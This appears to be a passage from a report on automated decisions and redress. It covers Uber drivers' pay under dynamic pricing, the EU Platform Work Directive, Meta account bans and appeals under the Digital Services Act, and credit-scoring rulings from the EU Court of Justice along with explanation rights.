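Uber's software also sets drivers' pay, and drivers have no more say over that than over a suspension. Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when fares rose. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. Software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors such as the location, the time and the probability that someone will cancel.

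Uber stopped showing drivers what their passengers had paid and banned them from asking. Around the end of 2024, it began to show drivers its average share of fares for the week, but still not its share of each fare. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

To see what the app no longer showed, the researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of their personal data. The 258 drivers supplied records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The files had no number linking each payment to a trip, so the researchers matched the two by time.

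| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting time spent waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation. They do not deduct fuel, insurance or maintenance costs. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's finding that waiting counts as working time, but Uber pays drivers only from when they accept a trip.

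Most of the fall in hourly pay seems to have come from longer waits. Dividing the first row of the table by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their time on paid work before the change and 53% after it. If the share had stayed at 60%, they would have earned about £21.54 an hour, so only around a fifth of the £3.14 fall came from lower pay for the trips themselves. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the new pricing system may not have caused most of the fall. Drivers in the workshop complained that Uber had recruited thousands of newcomers, and more competition for the same trips would lengthen waits under any pricing system. Uber has little reason to prevent this, because an extra waiting driver costs it almost nothing and gets passengers a car sooner.

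Changes in Uber's share of fares are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, since a fixed percentage could not vary from trip to trip. Uber now keeps more than half of the fare on some trips, and on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. Binns says in the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) that Uber takes a larger cut of more valuable trips.

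Uber can keep more money while its average share per trip stays the same, because it takes a larger percentage of higher fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £1 + £16 = £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. With a fixed share of 25%, it would have kept £12.50.

Before the audit appeared, Uber responded to press reports that its share could reach 47% by saying that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The audit's mean of 25% supports Uber's claim about averages, but the example shows why a stable average may not reassure drivers. Uber also calculates its share differently, subtracting discounts for passengers and fees it passes on to others.

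The rise in what Uber kept per hour, from £8.47 to £11.70, is probably less dramatic than it looks. Inflation was high between the two periods, and the figures do not appear to be adjusted for it. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the worst of the pandemic, and there are no usable data for the following year because Uber's files stopped recording passengers' fares. Uber also has to pay its other costs from this amount, so it is not all profit.

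Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before dynamic pricing and the year after, 93 earned less per hour under it and 21 earned more. Those who earned more had worked about as many hours and years as the others, but tended to accept a larger share of the trips they were offered. The difference was small and does not prove that Uber rewards drivers for accepting trips, but it does little to ease the fear that refusing them is risky.

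Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in later years. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023, far worse than guessing. Drivers who had learned which trips paid well presumably found that their experience no longer helped. The change may be smaller than these scores suggest, because a model trained on 2017 data still scored 0.79 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 data also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could learn the new pattern if Uber kept it unchanged for long enough.

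The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who ask for their data may be more likely to have had problems with the company. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed during the same period, so they cannot say how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing.

Even so, the audit documents a shift in bargaining power that does not depend on mistaken decisions. Under the old system, drivers could check Uber's share and earned more when fares rose. Now Uber can charge a passenger more without paying the driver more, and the driver cannot see on which trips it has done so. In 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working towards "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". If that comes to mean paying each driver the least they will accept, drivers will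 lose the protection of uniform terms. The audit did not test whether Uber already offers different drivers different pay for the same trip.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 to improve conditions for people who find work through apps. There are about 43 million of them in the EU. For suspensions it is stricter than the GDPR. Under Article 10 of the directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform cannot avoid this by pointing to a contract or to the worker's consent. Article 11 then gives the worker several ways to respond:

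1. The platform must give written reasons for the decision, at the latest on the day it takes effect.
2. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority to explain it.
3. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a specific written reply within two weeks.
4. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if it cannot.

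These rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive also makes it easier to be recognised as an employee. Alvarado (2026) explains in *EU Platform Work Directive* that the law will presume a worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform controls and directs the work. A platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. This moves the burden of proof from the worker to the platform, the reverse of Robodebt, which moved it from a government agency to individuals.

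The rules on suspension would have prohibited the automated fraud suspensions that the Dutch authority described, however brief they were. They help less with the driver's bills, because the platform does not have to keep the account open during a review. The driver in the example, with two weeks of savings, could run out of money on the day the reply is due. The reply comes from the platform itself, and a driver who is still unhappy has to go to court or find a regulator or union willing to take up the case.

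EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it, and that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published a day before the deadline, counted only three, leaving out Lithuania.

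Some of the other countries were close to complying. Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. Szabová expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). France, where the 171 drivers had complained, was still drafting its law. Germany had not published a draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for one, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

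Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law. The GDPR applies without this step, so a suspended driver in Paris or Berlin can still rely on Article 22. But that driver does not yet have a right to written reasons on the day of the suspension or to a reply within two weeks.

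## Social media account bans and outside dispute bodies

On 24 September 2026, Meta closed Toronto resident Jasmine Ault's 20-year-old Facebook account and both of her Instagram accounts without warning. In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), she says she could reach only Meta's chatbots, which could not resolve the problem. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), citing CBC News, reports that within minutes of appealing, Ault heard that Meta had closed her case and that she could not appeal again. Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

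Meta did not answer the journalists' questions, so it is unclear whether a person ever looked at Ault's case, but such a quick refusal suggests that no one did. If she lived in the EU, she could have taken the dispute to an independent body at little or no cost, an option most suspended Uber drivers don't have. However, platforms are free to ignore these bodies' rulings.

### From flag to final refusal

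Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over fraud and deception, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. She appealed. A week later, Meta refused and told her that it would permanently delete her information and that she could not request another review. Notebookcheck notes that Meta never told her which post was the problem.

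The user loses more at each stage. Once Meta disables an account, the owner cannot use it to reach friends or customers. Ault could not tell her contacts that she had not blocked them. During the appeal, a business page brings in no income. Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ, says in CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* that Meta promised an answer within one or two days, but he was still waiting after about 130. A final refusal can destroy photos and messages that exist nowhere else. The ban may also extend to other services. The technology writer M.G. Siegler lost access to WhatsApp, which many Europeans use to arrange work and childcare.

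Some ban notices also cite child sexual exploitation, as did those sent to Doak and to Megan Conte, a Canadian history teacher. Meta later apologised to Conte, according to The Independent's *Meta forced to apologize after teacher’s account is banned*. A 21-year-old woman in CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons* suspects that software flagged photos of her and another 21-year-old in bikinis. If she is right, software that judged the photos the same way on appeal would repeat the mistake, while a human reviewer could ask for proof of age.

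In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a bigger role in bans and appeals, although it maintains that people handle decisions like Hanson's. Users often seem to get further by going to a journalist than by filing an ordinary appeal. After hackers took over Athenia Rodney's accounts, she sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. Two other users got their accounts back only after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. Meta can evidently correct a mistake quickly when it has a reason to, but these stories don't show how many bans are wrong, because journalists choose strong cases.

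### Why leaving is so costly

A driver who leaves Uber for Lyft can carry much the same passengers for much the same money. A social network is harder to replace because it becomes more valuable to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. If Ault moved to a rival network, she would have to persuade her friends to come too, and they would have to persuade theirs. A ban therefore cuts her off from people who have no reason of their own to leave Meta.

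For a business, the loss is easier to measure in money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a page with 900,000 followers earns its owner €6,000 a month. If the owner starts again on another platform and only 5% of the followers come along, income falls to €300 a month, assuming it is proportional to followers. The first platform loses very little, because it has millions of other pages. Since moving elsewhere would be so damaging, the owner has reason to accept a smaller share of advertising revenue, or to avoid any subject the software might flag, even without ever having been banned.

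Data is also hard to move. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data they have provided, in a form that another service can read. The copy can save their photos, but it can't transfer their followers to a new platform. Many people think of making one only after losing their login. Meta told Canada's privacy commissioner that it gives users tools to download their information. The commissioner still opened an investigation, which included whether people could access their information after a ban, according to a letter published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026).

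Many websites let people sign in with Facebook, so a banned user may also lose access to services that have nothing to do with Meta. Within Meta, a problem with one account can make a user lose their other accounts too. There is a good reason for this, since a scammer banned from Facebook could otherwise continue on Instagram. But linking accounts also multiplies the effect of mistakes. If software wrongly flags 1% of accounts, and its errors are independent, someone with three linked accounts has a 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% chance of at least one false flag, and could lose all three as a result.

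### The platforms' case

Large platforms close millions of accounts, many of them fakes opened in bulk. No company could have a person investigate each account before closing it, but people might be able to handle the appeals. Suppose a platform closes 100 million accounts a year and receives a million appeals, each of which takes a reviewer 15 minutes. That is 250,000 hours of work, or about 160 full-time staff. But if scammers used software to appeal every closure, the platform would need nearly 16,000 reviewers, so it needs some way to filter out fake appeals, such as an identity check.

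Platforms also have reason to act quickly. Waiting for certainty before closing a predator's account leaves children at risk, and fraudsters can take a lot of money in a day. EU law requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal material. These are good reasons to act before hearing from the user, but they don't justify skipping the hearing altogether.

An appeal process that restores accounts too easily is also dangerous because thieves can use it. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Careful checks protect account owners from theft, but they frustrate people like Rodney, whose account had already been stolen.

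Meta also argues that its software is more accurate than its staff. Its spokesman told The New York Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If the 13% figure is a rate per decision and the new tools make 10% more decisions, total mistakes fall by only about 4% (0.87 × 1.10 ≈ 0.96). Even a larger improvement would not help the people the new tools still wrongly ban.

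### Do detailed reasons help rule-breakers?

Platforms can also argue for saying little because people who break the rules on purpose will learn from the explanation. If a platform reveals that it closes any account that sends more than 50 messages an hour, spammers will send 49. Honest users gain little from knowing the exact limit, so it makes sense to keep it secret.

The argument for secrecy is weaker when it comes to naming the post that led to the ban. Scammers are repeat players in Galanter's sense, and one who can easily open new accounts can find the post by testing. If one of 16 posts was responsible, the scammer can publish eight of them on a new account, see whether the platform closes it, and keep halving the group that contains the post, which identifies it in four tests. Platforms can slow this down by delaying bans or considering several signals together. But most banned users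 are one-shotters. An honest user has only one account, has already lost it, and cannot run any tests. Secrecy therefore takes some of scammers' time and effort, but it can make an honest user's appeal hopeless.

Meta told the Canadian commissioner that when it disables an account in Canada, it always tells the user which rule they broke, what kinds of behaviour the rule forbids, how it made the decision and how long they have to appeal. This is hard to reconcile with what Ault says she received. Meta's list leaves out the offending post, which Hanson needed in order to show that the post was not fraudulent.

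Platforms sometimes have good reason to withhold an explanation. A notice that describes the evidence could prompt a suspected child abuser to destroy the rest of it before the police arrive. An operator of thousands of fake accounts has no legitimate use for an explanation of how the platform found them. Yet even when the accusation is serious, a platform can often disclose something useful. In Rodney's case, the upload date and the device's rough location might have been enough to show that someone else had posted the illegal image, without his having to see it.

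Because explaining a ban can help rule-breakers, a platform is justified in keeping its detection methods secret, and in withholding more in certain kinds of case. But this risk does not justify telling a teacher or a shopkeeper only that their account broke the rules. If a platform says it has to treat everyone alike because it cannot tell honest users from scammers at the time of the ban, it should be less confident about the ban itself.

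### The appeal chain in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users three successive ways to respond to a ban.

1. **A statement of reasons (Article 17).** By the time the ban takes effect, the platform must explain which rule or law it relied on, which facts, whether it used software, and how to challenge the decision. The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow the user to make effective use of an appeal.
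2. **An internal complaint (Article 20).** The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means.
3. **An outside dispute body (Article 21).** The user can then choose among independent bodies that national regulators have certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide.

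The law exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk from the duty to give reasons, so providers can withhold reasons from spammers but must still give them to other users. Article 20 is looser, since a few employees supervising software as it rejects thousands of complaints might arguably satisfy it, although an appeal that software alone refused within minutes would not.

Outside dispute bodies charge users a nominal fee or nothing. The platform pays for the procedure even if it wins, unless the user has clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court, but few people will do so over a personal account.

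Many signs suggest that platforms do not follow the first two steps properly. In April 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, complained to the Irish regulator on behalf of a Facebook user that Meta was breaching Article 17. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the Act in 2025, and heise online's *DSA Report* lists inadequate reasons for account suspensions among the main subjects. HateAid's *Rights without Reach* (2025) reports serious deficiencies in the complaint systems of very large platforms, based on tests between April 2024 and July 2025. Because HateAid campaigns against online abuse, its tests started with reports of illegal content, not with bans.

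Meta's final message to Hanson is also troubling. She could not ask Meta for another review, but in Portugal she could have taken her case to an outside dispute body. Users who take such a message at face value will never contact one.

### What the dispute bodies have decided

Regulators in eight EU countries have certified nine dispute bodies, five of which have published reports. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) compare the results in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. They work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and Tremau, which sells content moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. Appeals Centre Europe, a larger body, gives its own figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, it started with a grant from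 the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions.

| | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Ineligible | Just under half | 49% |
| Decided without the platform's evidence | 72% of all decisions | 66% of decisions on restricted content that the platform should have supplied |
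| Platform found wrong after a full review | 59% | 72% |
| Cases handled as the body recommended | No consistent data | 65% |

These figures cover every kind of dispute, including complaints that a platform left hate speech online. As with insurance appeals, people choose which decisions to dispute, so the overturn rates are not error rates. Some published rates also include default rulings, which a dispute body makes when the platform has not sent the content. These rulings do not show that the platform made a mistake. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, including default rulings. If the Appeals Centre counted its own default rulings in the same way, its rate would rise from 59% to 88%.

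Default rulings are especially common for bans. By the end of March 2026, the Appeals Centre had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope. It got enough evidence to review fewer than 150 suspensions, and overturned 35% of those. So about 50 people, or 1% of those with eligible cases, won after an independent review of the evidence.

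TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. It sent the post to the Appeals Centre, which found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. In another case, the Appeals Centre upheld TikTok's ban on a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's home. Both users had their content reviewed, but this rarely happens for Facebook and Instagram users. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension cases, or about 2%.

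The 35% figure may be too low for the other cases if platforms mostly send evidence when they expect to win, or too high if they send it only when a case looks doubtful. The figures don't show which is more likely.

Many of the most painful cases are ineligible for outside review. The Appeals Centre does not handle disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped someone in Rodney's position. Hungary's dispute body has also rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack, because the body could not identify a separate decision to challenge.

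### Why platforms can afford to lose

To review a ban, the Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or send the user's profile text instead. In some cases they claim that a ban for repeated violations is outside Article 21. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can rule for the user.

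This puts the burden of proof on the platform, but the rule works only if losing has consequences. Suppose a dispute costs a platform €100 in fees whoever wins, and finding the post takes another €30 of staff time. Spending the extra €30 to send the post may get the platform a favourable ruling. But if it does nothing, it can ignore the adverse ruling that follows, so a company that considers only this dispute will save the €30.

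Eder and colleagues report that cases ended as User Rights had recommended nearly 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. The same law applies to both, so the difference must come partly from how willing each company is to cooperate, though the kinds of dispute may also differ. The share of users who got what they asked for was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

These rates determine whether a complaint is worth the effort. If an account is worth €500 to its owner, and the rates for all disputes apply to bans too, a complaint is worth about €345 on average against TikTok and less than €35 against Meta. The few hours spent filling in forms could easily be worth more than €35. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to decide, so a user who wins may find that Meta has already deleted the data they wanted back.

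Disputes can also end early when platforms cooperate. User Rights shows the platform the user's explanation before ruling, and in 35.8% of its completed cases the platform corrected itself at that point. The share was more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. So a user may only need someone at the platform to read the complaint.

Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay for each case, so a body that often rules for users may attract more business. Meta could therefore argue that the bodies are biased. The Act tries to prevent bias by requiring the bodies to be independent and forbidding any link between their staff's pay and the outcome. The Appeals Centre also upheld about two-thirds of the bans it was able to review, which would be surprising if it were trying to please users. If Meta doubts the rulings, it could send the bodies the evidence and let others compare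 the results.

Binding rulings would give users more power, but they would also let a private body order a platform to restore an account that might be dangerous. Making only certain duties binding, such as handing over the post or answering the ruling in writing, could avoid most of that risk. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators have been discussing common standards during 2026. Courthouse News reports that the head of the Appeals Centre has stopped short of calling the platforms systematically non-compliant.

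### Pressure from regulators

In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, agreed with a permanent ban on someone who had made severe threats against a journalist, but raised concerns about due process in Meta's bans more generally. One board member, Michael McConnell, wrote that users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

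Canada's privacy commissioner began discussing account recovery with Meta in February 2025. Meta reported improvements, but complaints kept rising, and the commissioner opened an investigation in April 2026. The Canadian Press' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports 60 complaints. On 3 December, Meta signed a letter promising to make reasonable efforts, within six months, to ban people more accurately and make the appeal option easier to find. It admitted no wrongdoing. The commissioner has suspended the investigation but can resume it if Meta does not meet its commitments and fails to fix the problem within 30 days of a warning.

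The European Commission has stronger powers. It opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not let users explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. A final finding could have led to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*.

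Meta offered changes, and the European Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out and could still be fined if it does not. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their challenge in a text box and attach up to three files.

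That would help users who know what they did, but someone in Hanson's position, who does not know which of thousands of posts Meta objected to, would have little to write in the box. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, counts unjustified account bans among the problems the agreement leaves unsolved. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, covers how users report illegal content and complain to Meta, but does not mention the evidence outside dispute bodies need.

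## Credit scores: refusals that follow a borrower from lender to lender

A borrower refused by one bank may get the same answer from every other bank, because they all look at the same credit score. By contrast, someone banned by Meta can open an account on a rival network, where they have no followers but also no record. The credit score usually comes from a company the borrower has never dealt with, so it can be hard to find anyone able to correct a mistake.

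### Three companies and one refusal

A loan refusal usually involves at least three companies. Data suppliers, such as card issuers and phone companies, report what people owe and whether they pay on time. A scoring company turns these reports into a number that predicts how likely each person is to repay. The lender then decides by comparing the number with a threshold, often also considering information of its own, such as the applicant's income.

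In Germany, the company SCHUFA both keeps records and calculates scores. In the United States, the work is divided among more companies. *Credit Scores* (2024) explains that lenders there report to three private credit bureaus, and that the most common scores are FICO, which the Fair Isaac Corporation launched in 1989, and VantageScore, which dates from 2006.

Suppose a phone company records a missed payment against the wrong customer, and a bank then refuses her a loan. The bank can tell her that it relied on her credit score. The scoring company can reply that it doesn't make loan decisions and that the phone company reported the missed payment. The phone company can say that its records show a missed payment and that it had no part in refusing the loan. Unlike a driver in a dispute with Uber, she may not know which company to argue with, because all three answers may be true.

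None of the three has much reason to correct the mistake. The bank has lost one customer, whom it probably thinks it was right to refuse. The scoring company sells to lenders, so the borrower cannot take her business elsewhere. The phone company may even gain from the error, because if a disputed €200 bill is holding up her mortgage, she has a strong reason to pay it whether or not she owes it.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

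In 2018, a woman whom the court papers call OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

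The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and people subject to them are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA owed OQ no such information, and the lender could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be a decision.

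In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the answer was yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Software alone must produce it. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring met this condition.
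3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulated how lenders used scores but not how companies produced them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which matters for the many borrowers who never complain.

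Under this ruling, a scoring company cannot escape its duties just because a bank employee signs the refusals. But those duties depend on how the bank uses the score, which the scoring company does not control. Producing the score would be a decision if the bank refuses everyone who scores below 90, but probably not if the bank treats the score as one factor among ten. A borrower usually can't tell how the bank she has applied to uses the score.

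On the same day, the CJEU also limited how long credit agencies can keep records of a past insolvency. When a German court releases a person from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register shows this for six months, but credit agencies kept the information for three years under their own code of conduct. The judges ruled that the agencies could not keep it longer than the public register did, so they must delete it two and a half years sooner.

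### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the scoring company must explain

OQ's case established who owes an explanation, and a later Austrian case dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

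In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. CK tried to enforce the ruling, but the city of Vienna decided that the company had already met its duty, although it had told her nothing more since the judgment. She went back to court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought she should see a list of scores that the company had calculated under the same rule over about a year, so that she could check its account.

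The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognised a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If CK's real score differed from the one she had seen, the company would have to explain that too.

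The judges also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. SCHUFA, by contrast, had decided for itself what to withhold from OQ. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

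A court may still see a scoring formula that the borrower cannot. She then has to rely on the court to find mistakes in the formula, but she has a separate right to see the data about herself and check it. This division of work is sensible because a judge can have an expert test the formula, and only the borrower is likely to know that she never had an account with a particular phone company.

The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's judgment. Hardly anyone would pursue a case for that long for the contract alone. However, the judgment is public and binds courts across the EU, so other borrowers can use it. Robodebt recipients could not use the tribunal's unpublished decisions in this way.

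### What a counterfactual explanation can hide

Telling someone how different data would have changed the result is called a counterfactual explanation. It is cheap to produce and easy to understand, but its usefulness depends on which difference the lender chooses to mention. A simple invented scoring rule shows why:

score = 2 × income in thousands − 15 × missed payments + 20

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant earns 40,000 a year and has one missed payment on file, so her score is 80 − 15 + 20 = 85, and the lender refuses her. It could truthfully tell her either of these things:

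- She would have been approved with an income of 47,500, because 95 − 15 + 20 = 100.
- She would have been approved with no missed payments, because 80 − 0 + 20 = 100.

The first statement offers recourse, since she can earn 7,500 more a year and apply again. But if the missed payment on the phone bill was someone else's, she already qualifies. With the second statement, she can find the mistake, contest the refusal by showing that the payment wasn't hers, and get the loan on her present income.

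Software that generates such explanations usually looks for a small change the applicant could make. She can't undo a missed payment, so the software may leave it out and recommend a higher income. Huang and Grote consider this a general problem, because the facts that matter most in a challenge, such as race or age in a discrimination case, tend to be ones people cannot change. Because many counterfactuals are true at once, a provider can also choose those that suit it, a practice other researchers call explanation hacking.

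In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it judges her debts too high for her income. If the explanation gives the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she can work out that her real ratio was already low enough and that the bank must have made an error. An explanation of anything else would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote think it would be much easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

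This would also help when correcting an error is not enough to change the decision. Suppose the applicant in the first example had two missed payments on file, one of which was not hers. Her score would be 70, and removing the false entry would raise it to 85, still too low for the loan. A counterfactual explanation might leave out the false entry, because removing it alone would not have got her the loan. But removing it would halve the extra income she needed, from 15,000 to 7,500.

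Huang and Grote also suggest letting people ask the software their own questions. The applicant could ask what her score would have been without the missed payment. Someone who suspected discrimination could ask what would have happened if they had been a man, or white, or both. There may be many combinations to check, since there are seven ways to change one or more of three characteristics, and 1,023 ways with ten.

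The lender would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers can reveal how the software works or private information about other people. In the example, three well-chosen questions would reveal the entire formula if every answer included the score. Applicants would therefore need to choose their questions carefully, and Huang and Grote propose giving them a case worker to help. Even the most useful answer would show only that the missed payment led to the refusal, so the applicant would still need evidence that the missed payment was not hers.

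Under the CJEU's ruling, a lender could still send the borrower only the advice about her income. Her right to see her own data is therefore essential alongside the explanation, but it helps her only if she knows about it and uses it.

### Reasons and disputes in the United States

American law puts more emphasis on reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them, and a low score is not specific enough. The applicant in the example might learn that the lender refused her because of a missed payment and insufficient income, though she would not learn how much each reason mattered. These reasons would alert her to the false entry more reliably than a single counterfactual.

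If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to identify the bureau and tell the borrower that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify. This rule favours the borrower on paper, but the bureau asks the company that supplied the disputed entry to check it, and a phone company that looks up its own mistaken record may confirm the mistake.

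The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. This is useful information, but it means American law accepts the division of responsibility that the CJEU rejected in OQ's case.

These rights are weaker for data that does not come from a bureau. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on who supplied the record. If a bureau supplied it, the borrower can get a copy and dispute it. If the landlord supplied it directly, federal law lets the borrower ask what kind of information the lender used, but there is no bureau to investigate a mistake. The Federal Reserve has also warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

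From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct it, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The applicant would then see the missed payment whichever reason the lender chose to give. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. That could matter for errors in credit records, since companies that collect payments also record who has missed one.

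The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is struggling with the number of complaints it receives. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before. The CFPB blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. The figures cover all kinds of financial complaints, so they are weak evidence of how many credit reports are wrong. If the CFPB is right about the abuse, it has the same problem as a platform that receives thousands of fake appeals, and any filter it adds could also stop people with genuine complaints.

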